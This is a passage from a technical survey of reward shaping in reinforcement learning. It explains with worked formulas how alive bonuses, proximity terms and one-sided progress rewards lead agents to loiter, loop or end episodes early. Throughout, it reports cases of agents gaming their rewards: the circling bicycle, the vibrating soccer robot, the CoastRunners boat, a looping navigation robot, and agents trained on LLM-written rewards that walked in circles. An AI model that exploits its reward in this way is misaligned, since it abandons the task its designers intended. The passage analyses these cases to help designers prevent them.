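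Their evidence comes from one algorithm and simple simulated bodies, and they tested the size of the bonus on only one character. But others have also seen characters stand still to collect the bonus. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents with PPO, another common algorithm, on standard simulated control tasks. In one case, without discounting or information about the time left, the agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

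### The pancake and the paused game

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the catalogue that Krakovna and colleagues keep, lists two well-known agents that delay an ending. One is a simulated pancake-making robot from *Pass the Butter // Pancake bot*, a 2018 project made with the Unity game engine. The robot learned to throw the pancake as high as possible, which maximised the pancake's time off the ground. If the episode ends when the pancake lands, a reward for time off the ground is an alive bonus, and a higher throw earns more of it. The designer presumably wanted the robot to keep the pancake in the pan and used time off the ground as a proxy for that.

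The other case is PlayFun, a game-playing program from a 2013 paper by Tom Murphy. When it played Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The incentive to do this exists without an alive bonus. If losing carries a penalty L and is n steps away, the discounted penalty is γⁿL, which an endless pause reduces to zero. Even without discounting, the program never incurs the penalty if the loss never comes. The incentive comes from the task's own penalty for losing, combined with an action that can postpone the loss forever, so removing added reward terms would not eliminate it. The pancake robot fits the theory of constants well, but PlayFun fits only the broader lesson that agents avoid endings that carry a penalty.

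### Constants that come from a classifier

A designer can also introduce an alive bonus or a time penalty unintentionally. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without access to the task's real reward. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive.

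*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of reward formula can matter more than the demonstrations. Its example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A rival policy takes the same route but returns once from the second state to the first before reaching the goal.

The move from the first state to the second makes up half of both the expert's and the rival's moves, so the best possible classifier gives it a D of 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the rival's, so its D is 2/3. The first formula turns these into rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477, and the step back earns about zero. At a gamma of 0.99, the agent earns more by looping, which is worth about 1.06, than by following the expert's route, which is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477,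 or about 0.77. The expert's route would be worth more only if the first move earned less than about 0.01.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reaches a similar result with an idealised classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero for any other. If the agent follows the expert until the last move and then alternates between wrong and right actions forever, its discounted return is at least as high as the expert's whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ². This holds for γ of about 0.618 or more, and the values used in practice are almost always higher.

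They then tested the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal. In DoorKey, it has to find a key and unlock a door first. Reaching the goal is the only way to end either task early. The other three tasks can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

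For comparison, they fixed D at 0.5 in some runs, so the classifier contributed no information and the reward was a constant, positive or negative. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task, with three training runs per entry.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, never negative | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
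| Positive constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned, never positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned, either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with the never-negative reward ran every task to the time limit, although they had 1,000 expert demonstrations to learn from. With the negative constant, agents solved Empty every time without learning anything from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In RedBlueDoors, where the blue door offered a quicker way to end the episode, they never succeeded. In GoToDoor, they went to the nearest door to end the episode, and Jena and colleagues note that this door has a one in four chance of being red.

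These runs had no base reward, so they show which way each constant pushes an agent but not how large a constant must be to override a task's reward. The directions match the derivation in every column. In DoorKey, the negative constant gave the agent a reason to leave, and the goal was the only exit there too. The score was low because the agent had to find and use a key before it could leave.

The last row uses log(D) − log(1 − D), which rewards moves that resemble the expert's and penalises the others. Jena and colleagues argue that an agent no longer gains by looping, because each wrong move in the loop loses as much reward as a right one gains. Early in training, however, the classifier easily tells a clumsy agent from an expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end their episodes early instead of learning to imitate. The argument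 by Jena and colleagues assumes a classifier that already recognises the expert's actions perfectly. Their results favour the formula on these five tasks, but they don't rule out this early bias towards ending episodes in tasks where a quick exit is easier to find.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes an agent that also rushed to an exit under a hand-written reward. A coworker was training it to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave as fast as possible. Irpan says the story is secondhand and he has not seen a video of it. The grid tasks are stronger evidence for the same mechanism.

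### Paying for the end of an episode

A designer who wants to keep a constant can add c/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last move, in place of the usual c. The same correction follows from treating the end of the episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it keeps receiving c at every step. Ending the episode is then worth c + γc/(1 − γ), which equals c/(1 − γ). By convention, the absorbing state has a reward of zero, which is why a constant gives the agent an incentive to prolong or end the episode.

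Kostrikov and colleagues used this idea for imitation learning. They added absorbing states to both the expert's and the agent's records, marked them with an extra input, and let the classifier learn a reward for them. The learned reward for being finished is high if experts tend to finish early and low if they keep going. They also tried using a formula to compute the infinite sum of absorbing-state rewards and adding it to the last reward, but training was much less stable.

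A single absorbing state does not distinguish between good and bad endings. Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, built with PPO, succeeded in 26% of episodes in GoToDoor, compared with 97% for the reward that could take either sign. This is less of a problem in ordinary shaping, where the base reward still differs between good and bad endings, than in imitation learning, which has no base reward.

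The corrected rewards can still seem to encourage bad endings. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that should fetch coffee and whose episode ends if it breaks a decoration. With gamma at 0.9 and a potential of zero for every ending, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking the decoration before it has the coffee, and 1.0 for breaking it afterwards. The designer can't lower the potential of the bad ending alone, because the guarantee requires the same value for all endings. The reward is harmless in the long run because an agent that does nothing before getting the coffee receives 0.09 at every step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

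A learner still has to discover this balance. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards on the final move, positive or negative, can lead an agent to concentrate on any ending it has found or to avoid all endings, including the goal. Bahrpeyma adds that a potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be zero at the end, so the designer has to set it to zero there.

The correction can also remove the guidance the designer wanted. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider a task that gives reward only at the goal. If the final potential is always zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, whether the agent came close or not. They keep the final potential and accept the bias. One learner trains on the biased reward and chooses the actions, while a second learns from the same experience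 using only the base reward. They prove that the second learner still converges to the optimal policy of the original task, provided its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions.

### When the clock ends the episode

Training programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the real task has no deadline. A learner that treats this cutoff as a true ending misjudges the total value of a constant per-step reward or penalty. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty for never finishing is 100. If the learner treats a cutoff after 200 steps as the end, it estimates a total of only about 87, and with a cutoff after 50 steps, about 39.

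Many methods, including Q-learning, update their estimates using the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner keep bootstrapping at a time-limit cutoff, as if the episode had continued, and stop only at a true ending, where there is no next state. With this change, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to make a simulated one-legged robot hop for at least a million steps. Reda and colleagues also found significant improvements with TD3, especially for bodies that often reached the time limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes treating the two endings differently as standard practice for learners that reuse stored experience.

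Grześ applies the zero-potential rule to any state where an episode stops, including at a cutoff. But if the learner bootstraps at the cutoff, its value estimate for the last state s_T already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential. The designer should then keep the usual potential there and set it to zero only at true endings.

If the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either wait, for a reward of 0, or jump into a trap, for a reward of 1 followed by a penalty of 1 per step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn to do without observing the remaining time. When they added the remaining time to the hopping robot's observations, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

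### Current practice with legged robots

Designers of walking robots usually keep the constant alive bonus and adjust the other rewards around it. *TAGA* (2026), on humanoid locomotion, gives an alive term a weight of 3.0 and ends the episode when the robot falls. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate motion clips, describes ending an episode at a fall as a form of reward shaping, because the character then earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Ending the episode early also keeps the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. It discourages falling only if staying up would have earned a positive reward, and it encourages falling if the rewards are mostly negative.

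Some designers therefore prevent the total from going negative. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a reward for the four-legged Go1 robot with a floor of zero on each step's total. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) makes every term non-negative. Its training method multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that rises as the robot violates its safety limits. A penalty for using too much power would shrink by the same factor, and the worst violations would cancel it, so the robot instead gets a bounded reward for using little power. Non-negative rewards remove the incentive to end the episode early but bring back the incentive to prolong it, so they are better suited to a robot that should keep walking than to one that should finish a job.

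Another safeguard is a fixed penalty for a bad ending. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) gives its robot a penalty of 4, after scaling, for a fall. A one-time penalty of P outweighs an endless penalty of k per step only if P is greater than k/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 4 therefore outweighs an average penalty of less than 0.04 per step. A robot that expected to lose more than that per step would still gain by falling.

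*Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) gives a reward of 400 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step. It also penalises three ways an episode can end in failure: 10 if the robot's body touches something, 40 if it runs out of time and 50 if it gets stuck. On these terms alone, a robot that had no chance of reaching the goal would lose less by hitting a wall immediately than by continuing to the time limit. The design relies on the success reward, and on further rewards for moving towards the goal, to make the attempt worthwhile.

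## Proximity, contact and progress terms

An alive bonus is the same wherever the agent goes. To guide an agent towards a goal, designers tie the added reward to its distance from the goal, and they can do so in three ways that look much alike in code:

- A proximity term gives p for every step the agent spends near the goal.
- A one-sided progress term gives c for each step that brings the agent nearer and nothing for a step away.
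- A full-difference term gives c for each step nearer and takes c for each step away.

The table shows the undiscounted reward that an agent near the goal receives for single moves and for a round trip of one step toward the goal and one step back.

| Added term | Step nearer | Step back | Standing still | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | p | p | p | 2p |
| One-sided progress | c | 0 | 0 | c |
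| Full difference | c | −c | 0 | 0 |

Only the full difference passes the loop test. The one-sided progress term from the corridor fails when the agent moves back and forth, and the proximity term fails even if the agent doesn't move.

### When loitering beats finishing

Suppose an agent is one move from a goal worth G, inside the zone where each step brings p, and reaching the goal ends the episode. It can enter the goal and collect G. It can also stay where it is and collect p + γp + γ²p + …, which adds up to p/(1 − γ). Loitering is the better choice whenever

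p/(1 − γ) > G.

With a gamma of 0.99, a goal worth 10 and a p of 0.2, staying is worth 20, so the best policy is never to finish. Finishing becomes better when p falls below 0.1, a hundredth of the goal reward. This threshold is 1 with a gamma of 0.9 and 0.01 with a gamma of 0.999. It is the same for an agent that is inside the zone but several moves from the goal, because the agent collects p whether it moves toward the goal or stands still. With a fixed time limit and no discounting, any positive p makes it best to wait and enter the goal on the last possible step.

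The calculation is the same as for an alive bonus, but the reward is harder to repair because it applies in only one region. A constant bonus everywhere became safe once a lump sum was added to the final move. To make a reward of 0.2 per step inside the zone safe, the designer would need a potential of −20 inside and zero outside. The agent would then lose 19.8 on entering the zone and gain 20 on leaving it, so the safe version penalises entering the zone, which the designer wanted to encourage.

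A positive potential inside the zone rewards the agent for arriving but gives it no reason to stay, as the designer intended. If the potential is 10, the agent gains 9.9 when it enters the zone, loses 0.1 for each further step there, and loses 10 when it leaves, whether it goes on to the goal or back out.

Designers can also write a proximity term as a penalty that grows with distance. The agent then gets a negative reward at every step, which gives it the same incentives as a time penalty.

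### Longer loops

If each round of an L-step loop yields a reward of g at its start, repeating the loop forever is worth g/(1 − γᴸ). Standing still is a one-step loop, so setting L to 1 gives the loitering formula.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, work out g for one-sided progress. An agent that completes a loop ends where it began, so the potential rises by as much in total as it falls. The one-sided term counts only the rises, so g is half the sum of the absolute changes. Every loop on which the distance changes therefore brings a positive reward.

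They apply this to MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks in which an agent can step forward or turn. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes two steps and four quarter-turns, or six actions. On their 9-by-9 grid, with potentials that rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, each round trip earns a bonus of about 0.118. With a gamma of 0.99, repeating it forever is worth about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or 2.0. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets less than 2 in total, with less than 1 from the task and at most 1 from the bonus.

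### The bicycle

The best-known example of one-sided progress comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward encouraged this.

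A bicycle can't move backwards, so the closest it can come to pacing back and forth is riding in a circle. If the goal is far away, each lap takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer and then the same distance away again, but only the approach affected the reward.

Later retellings change the details. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent circles the goal instead of the starting point. But a circle centred on the goal keeps the distance constant, so the agent would get no reward for getting nearer. Parr describes the added reward as one for balancing, which would make it a kind of alive bonus. Only the original account fits the theory of one-sided progress, and it needs no assumption about how hard it is to turn a bicycle.

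In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a 20-by-20 grid, small enough to run many times. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It received an added reward of 1 for each move right or down, and nothing for moving left or up. They ran 50 training runs of 100 episodes each, and an episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The agent got worse over time as it discovered a loop and stopped heading for the goal.

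Under the loop formula with their gamma of 0.99, an agent next to the goal can earn a discounted return of 0.99/(1 − 0.99²), or about 49.7, by stepping back and forward forever. Entering the goal earns the added 1 plus the goal reward, so the goal reward would have to be about 49 before entering was the better choice. A designer who thinks of 1 as a small hint is unlikely to expect the goal to need such a large reward.

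In another version, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave the same advice through a potential that the agent learned during training as a second value function. This agent learned much faster than one without advice. They present the method as policy-invariant, but they also show that its added reward converges, on average, to the original one-sided reward. These claims are hard to reconcile for an agent that trains long enough, because a term that equals the one-sided reward on average should favour the same policies. A fixed potential equal to the column number plus the row number avoids this difficulty. It rewards moves right and down and penalises moves left and up, and Harutyunyan and colleagues note that it does better at the beginning because the agent doesn't have to learn the potential first.

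Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested one-sided advice on a task with no goal to reach, balancing a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. The agent received a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This bonus did much less damage than the one on the grid, and they explain that a rewarding loop can be good when the task is to keep going. The bonus still changed which policy was best, because a perfectly upright pole leans in neither direction and the ideal policy for the task would therefore earn no bonus.

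### The soccer robot

Ng and colleagues reported another early case, in which a soccer robot received an added reward for touching the ball. Possession helps a team score, so the reward looked sensible. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as it could.

Each touch requires the robot to lose contact and regain it, so the shortest loop takes two steps. At a gamma of 0.99, a reward of c per touch is worth c/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50c, if the robot vibrates forever. Suppose scoring is worth 10 and ends the episode, and the robot needs another 50 steps to score. The discounted value of scoring is then about 6.1, so vibrating is worth more if c is more than about 0.12. Parr remarks that two rewards like these are hard to balance. The threshold depends on gamma and the number of steps to the goal, so a value of c that works in one part of the field can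 fail in another.

Ng and colleagues traced such failures to rewards that were not potential-based and proposed potentials built from distances or subgoals. With a distance potential, the bicycle loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gained by approaching. A designer could treat contact with the ball the same way, by giving states in which the robot has the ball a potential of 1 and all others zero. The robot then gains 0.99 when it reaches the ball and loses 1 when it loses contact, so it gains nothing by vibrating. A bonus that the agent can collect only once per episode raises different questions, because the agent can't exploit it by repeating the action.

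### Leaving out the discount factor

In the corridor, leaving the discount factor out of a potential-based term made pacing the best policy. To show what the omission does, Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the correct term into the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). Rearranged, this gives

plain difference = potential-based term + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Omitting the discount factor gamma from the shaping reward adds a small proximity term. With a gamma of 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1% of the potential of every state it enters.

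This leftover is much less dangerous than an ordinary proximity term. Over an endless episode, the weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the leftover's total is a weighted average of the potentials along the path. That total stays between the lowest and highest potentials however close γ is to 1, whereas the value of loitering under a fixed p grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

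It can still decide a close contest. Suppose the goal is behind a wall, 10 metres away in a straight line, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance. Nine one-metre steps take the agent to a dead end 1 metre from the goal. The only open route leads 10 metres further away first and then 20 metres back to the goal. With a gamma of 0.99, the plain difference makes the dead end worth

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸ ≈ 8.65.

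The open route gives ten losses of 1 and then twenty gains of 1, which total about 6.91 after discounting, plus 0.747 times the goal reward. If the goal reward is below about 2.3, the agent gets a higher return by staying at the dead end forever. With the correct term, shaping adds exactly 10 to the return of each choice, so the open route is better for any positive goal reward.

Programmers may drop the discount factor because the correct shaping term can look like a bug when the reward log shows a small penalty for moving the right way. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko point out that with positive potentials, discounting makes the shaping reward negative for small improvements. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 101 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100, or −0.01.

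### A navigation agent that would not stop

Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) came close to a controlled test of the theory in *OVRL-v2* by training the same agent with two versions of one shaping term. The task was image navigation, in which a simulated robot starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to find the goal from a picture taken there. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of the goal in at most 1,000 steps.

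They began with a reward from an earlier system by Al-Halah and colleagues, with these parts:

- 5 for stopping within a metre of the goal, and 5 more for stopping there while facing it to within 25 degrees
- the decrease in walking distance to the goal on each step, negative if the distance grew
- a penalty of 0.01 per step
- inside a radius of one metre only, the decrease in the angle between the robot's heading and the goal

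The distance part is a full difference, and so is the angle part inside the radius, where turning towards the goal brings a reward and turning away brings an equal penalty. But turning away outside the radius brings no penalty. The robot can therefore enter facing away from the goal, turn to face it and collect the reward, leave, turn away again and re-enter. Yadav and colleagues found that their agent repeated this loop and never ended the episode.

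Suppose, in the loop formula, that one round takes 20 steps and earns a reward of 1 for turning one radian (about 57 degrees). In 1,000 steps the robot can complete 50 rounds, worth 40 after step penalties, while stopping correctly is worth 10. Discounting considerably weakens the incentive to loop. With a gamma of 0.99, endless rounds are worth only about 4.5, and the robot would have to turn about 2 radians per round for looping to beat stopping at once.

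Yadav and colleagues traced the problem to the angle term not being a difference of potentials, so they rewrote it as one. The reward is now the decrease in the angle, which is set to π, the value for facing directly away, whenever the robot is outside the radius. A robot that enters at 60 degrees to the goal gains about 2.09 at the edge and another 1.05 when it turns to face the goal. If it then leaves, it loses all 3.14.

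They compared the two rewards on a large network and a small one. Path efficiency here is a score from 0 to 100. A failure counts as zero, and a success counts for less the longer the robot's path was relative to the shortest one.

| Network | Angle term | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Original | 76.5% | 44.1 |
| Large | Rewritten | 82.0% | 58.7 |
| Small | Original | 60.6% | 27.9 |
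| Small | Rewritten | 59.9% | 33.5 |

With the original term, the large network trained normally for about 300 million steps. Then its training reward rose sharply, while its success rate and path efficiency in unseen buildings fell steeply. With the rewritten term, both measures kept improving. The table understates the collapse because Yadav and colleagues tested each agent every 25 million steps and reported the version with the highest success rate.

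Besides removing the loop, the rewritten term rewards the robot as soon as it enters the radius. This may guide the robot better even if it would never have circled under the original term, so it could account for some of the gain in the table. The training curves are stronger evidence of exploitation, because weaker guidance doesn't easily explain why reward rose while success fell.

The rewritten term also differs slightly from the one in the theorem because it uses the plain difference. With discounting, it therefore has the leftover described above, and a robot that stops keeps the credit for its final angle. Neither effect matters much here, because the leftover from the angle can shift the comparison between two policies by at most π, against a reward of 10 for a good stop, and the task requires the robot to finish facing the goal. Yadav and colleagues only had to remove the loop to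 stop the behaviour.

### Did scale cause it?

Yadav and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the flaw because it only appears in sufficiently large experiments. They have good evidence that the length of training matters. Anyone who had stopped training the large network at 250 million steps, half of the full run, would have seen an agent that was still improving.

The evidence that network size matters is weaker. The small network's success rate barely changed with the new term, which fits the idea that it never learned to exploit the old one. But the small network had about 21.5 million parameters, used an older architecture and was trained from scratch, while the large one had 179.2 million, used a vision transformer and had already learned to process images of buildings before the navigation training. Any of these differences could have helped the large network find the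 loop. Yadav and colleagues also give only one score for each combination, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The small network's path efficiency improved from 27.9 to 33.5. The network may have circled a little before stopping, or the reward at the edge of the radius may have led it there more directly.

The case still supports Krakovna and colleagues' point that a better learner can expose a dormant flaw. The original term was exploitable from the first step of training, and the loop was available to the small network too. A test run with a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a term is safe. Checking whether the reward sums to zero around the edge of the radius takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the agent.

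### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Two years later, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in the same simulator and collection of buildings. In *Sight Over Site*, they trained a robot to find a spot from which it could see a given target. At each step the robot received up to 0.2 for facing the target, even through a wall, and a penalty of up to 1 for facing away. During training it often rotated in place until time ran out, collecting the reward for facing the target.

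This is a proximity term based on angle instead of distance, since it rewarded the robot for being aligned with the target rather than for becoming aligned. However, with the weights Kuhlmann and colleagues published, the robot earns more by finishing than by loitering. An episode lasts 100 steps, each step subtracts 0.05, and running out of time subtracts 10. A robot that faces the target throughout collects at most 99 × 0.15 = 14.85 and ends with 4.85. Success earns 10, plus about 5 for the distance covered on a typical route.

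The robot may stand still because moving risks a collision, which also ends the episode and gives a reward of −10. If success is worth 15, setting out is better than standing still only for a robot that succeeds in at least about 60% of its attempts. Early in training, the robot crashes far more often than this allows, so it learns to stay put, just as the two-legged walker with the large alive bonus learned to stand. The loop test correctly flags the term, but the inequality for the optimal policy would have passed it.

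Kuhlmann and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for staying in nearly the same place for more than three steps, so standing still loses reward overall. With this penalty, the robot found the target in 81% of test episodes when any collision counted as failure. If they had instead rewarded the change in alignment, as Yadav and colleagues did, they would not have needed to guess the size of the penalty.

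Another way to discourage pacing is to make the penalty for retreat larger than the reward for approach. *Physical Embodiment Enables Information Processing Beyond Explicit Sensing in Active Matter* (2025) describes an agent that has to reach a target while an unseen flow disturbs it. It receives 1 for each step nearer and −2 for each step away. The agent loses 1 on a round trip, so it gains nothing by pacing, although the term fails the loop test by the same margin as a one-sided reward of 1. But the term also discourages movement that sometimes goes wrong. An agent earns a positive reward on average only if more than two thirds of its steps bring it nearer. On a detour around an obstacle, it loses 1 for every step away that it later makes up, whereas under the full difference the two steps cancel. Unless the reward at the target is large enough, an agent in a strong current might earn more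 by not trying to reach it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most direct recent comparison of a one-sided distance bonus with potential-based shaping. They preregistered their conditions and statistical tests, and trained PPO agents that could see only a small area around them. Each task had a barrier with a single gap, a wall in one and a line of deadly lava in the other. None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned its task. With a potential based on straight-line distance, agents learned about as well as without shaping. A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles helped them learn faster on the lava task.

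The safe terms also had problems. Their potentials were negative until the episode ended, so falling into the lava earned a positive shaping reward, as breaking the decoration did in the coffee example. Halfway to the goal, that reward was about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. A new agent has not yet learned that the shaping rewards even out over the episode, and agents with the straight-line potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

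In the task with the wall and the smaller field of view, some agents also got stuck in loops under the shortest-path potential and never learned to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. They raised all the potentials so that standing still earned a small negative reward instead, but some agents still got stuck. Circling alone therefore does not show that an agent has exploited a reward term, since these agents circled under a term that left the ranking of policies unchanged, apart from a small effect of the time limit.

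## Bonuses for events and for novelty

Designers often give an agent a fixed bonus for a useful event, such as passing a checkpoint or picking up a key. If the agent can repeat the event and collect the bonus each time, the bonus fails the loop test, as the soccer robot's reward for touching the ball did. Designers usually fix this by giving the bonus only the first time the event happens in each episode.

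### What a once-only bonus can still change

A once-only bonus can do only limited damage because the agent can't collect it repeatedly, whereas repeatable bonuses have no such limit. If the once-only bonuses in a task add up to at most B, the best policy under the combined reward falls short of the best base return by at most B, because the bonuses can't make up for a larger loss.

A bonus below the ceiling can still change which path is best. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and is 20 moves away by the direct route, while a longer route takes 30 moves and passes a checkpoint that gives the bonus on the fifth. With a gamma of 0.99, the direct route is worth 8.26 and the longer one 7.47 plus 0.96 times the bonus, so the longer route is better if the bonus is above about 0.82. If the checkpoint were in a pit that the agent couldn't leave, a bonus of 9 would make entering the pit better than reaching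 the goal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, draw the same distinction between once-only bonuses, which can still change the preferred path, and repeated ones, which can also favour delay.

Comparing paths reveals this fault, because two routes complete the same task but only one earns the bonus. The loop test alone doesn't reveal it. For a bonus to be given only once, the state must record whether the agent has collected it. An agent that visits the checkpoint and walks back to the start is therefore in a different state from the one it began in, so it hasn't completed a loop.

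### Turning a subgoal into a potential

The simplest way to make a subgoal bonus safe is to give the subgoal state a positive potential and every other state a potential of zero, as in the safe version of the soccer robot's reward. But the agent then loses the bonus on its next move, even if that move takes it towards the goal.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) compares this design with a potential that counts the subgoals the agent has reached so far, in the right order, and so stays raised between subgoals. With a potential of 1 per subgoal and a gamma of 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 at the first subgoal, loses 0.01 on each later step, gains 0.98 at the second subgoal and loses 0.02 on each step after that. If the potential drops to zero at the end of the episode, the agent loses 2 on the last move, and the discounted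 total of the shaping reward is zero whether or not it visited the subgoals.

The count depends on the agent's history as well as its location. Okudo and Yamada proved that policy invariance still holds with this change, which amounts to adding the history to the state. But their proof assumes an endless run, and their published algorithm doesn't reset the potential when an episode ends, so the agent keeps a small reward for having visited the subgoals. In their navigation tasks, each of the two subgoals was worth a hundredth of the goal reward, so the bias could change which policy scored best only when the policies' returns were very close.

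They asked volunteers to choose the subgoals and tested the designs on three tasks. The table covers two of these tasks, one in which an agent walks through four connected rooms and one in which a robot arm has to pick up a box and move it to a target.

| Added term | Four rooms: episodes needed to finish within 50 steps | Four rooms: steps per episode after training | Robot arm: success after training |
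|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 24.9 | 63% |
| Potential at the subgoal only | 376 | 552 | 51% |
| Count of subgoals reached | 35.9 | 19.1 | 73% |
| Count, with random subgoals | 37.7 | 19.1 | 53% |

The first potential made learning far slower in the four rooms, though it did no harm in the third task, a pinball game. The counting potential had the best averages, but its advantage over no shaping in the four rooms was not statistically significant. Subgoals chosen at random worked almost as well there, probably because about 65% of random cells lay on an optimal route.

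### A boat, two arcade games and a Lego block

The best-known repeatable bonus comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in a 2016 OpenAI post, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored about 20% higher than human players. Its points came from the targets, although Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) write in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that it short-circuited the track by crashing into obstacles.

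The loop depended on repeated bonuses for the same targets, so a once-only bonus for each target would have removed it, but would not necessarily have made the boat race. The score was the whole reward, so if the designers had rewritten the targets as a potential, every policy would have had the same return. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimal policies for a base reward, and this agent had no base reward for finishing.

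The same fault occurs in two arcade games. In Elevator Action, an agent stayed near the start and repeatedly killed enemies for small rewards instead of moving through the building. In Qbert, a program lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. It lost a life in the fall, but the points for the enemy earned it a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely. Each pass through either loop gives a positive total reward. The agents exploited an added reward term only if the task is to clear the levels, since points are the base reward when the aim is a high score.

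In 2017, Popov and others reported that a robot arm had flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it. The rewarded event was badly defined, so a bonus given only once would still have rewarded the flip. If the base reward had correctly described a finished stack, the designers could have turned the height of the block's bottom face into a potential, which at worst would have misled the arm during learning.

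### Rewards written by a language model

Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write shaping rewards as short Python functions, then trained PPO agents on them, mostly in MiniGrid. The functions could keep a record within each episode, so the model could write once-only bonuses.

In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Wang and colleagues describe a reward function for this task that added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles, accumulating a high reward but succeeding in only about 5% of episodes. The loop formula predicts this. At their gamma of 0.99, stepping forward forever gives a discounted return of 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. Turns add no reward, but a circle in which two thirds of the steps go forward still gives about 1.3. They call this failure reward flooding and found that it recurred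 in the functions they inspected.

They also compared success rates with and without shaping, averaged over ten training runs. The "revised" column is for functions that the model could rewrite up to three times after it was given the results of short trial runs.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
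| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

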